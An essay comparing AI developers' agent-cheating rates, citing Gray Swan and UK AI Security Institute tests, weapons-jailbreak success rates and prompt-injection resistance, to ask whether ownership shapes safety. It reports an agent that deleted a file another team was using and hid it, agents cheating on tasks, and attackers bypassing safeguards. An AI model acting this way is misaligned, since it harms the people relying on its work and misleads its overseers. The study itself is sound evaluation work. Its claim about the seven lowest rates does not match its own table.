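Testing a developer's models avoids having to judge the developer by its promises. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the rates below.

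| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But Google's highest-rate and lowest-rate models differ by 54.8 percentage points, more than Grok 4.7 differs from GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Google models had the same parent company, so ownership cannot explain the difference. The error ranges are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also had a measured rate of 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

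Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the winner of the test, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that it favored OpenAI, but it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the test.

An earlier British test put the two leaders in the opposite order. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The test used older models and a narrower set of tasks. CyberScoop reports that the researchers attributed cheating to training techniques rather than to the models' capability. A board can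 influence training through the staff and priorities it approves, but engineers choose the techniques.

Cheating is also a poor test of whether a board cares about outsiders, because customers dislike agents that delete their files. Safeguards against weapons are a better test. Gray Swan's attackers broke through Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical weapons in 5.7% of attempts, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, a type of attack that mainly threatens customers. This is what one would expect if a profit-driven board spent more on protecting customers than outsiders, but Google's high cheating rates do not fit that explanation.

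Researchers cannot isolate the effect of ownership by comparing only five or six developers that differ in so many other ways. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about catastrophic AI before they chose their companies' legal structures, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies sell agents to businesses that need reliable work, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising. DeepSeek operates under different laws.

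Researchers would learn more by following one developer through a change of control, as Hausman did with nuclear plants. Musk controlled xAI both before and after SpaceX bought it, so xAI's fall in the Index after the purchase is not such a case. OpenAI restructured in 2025, but its models became much more capable during the following year, which makes the effect of the restructuring hard to separate. If Zuckerberg or Musk gave up control, researchers could study what changed while most of the staff, models and customers stayed the same.
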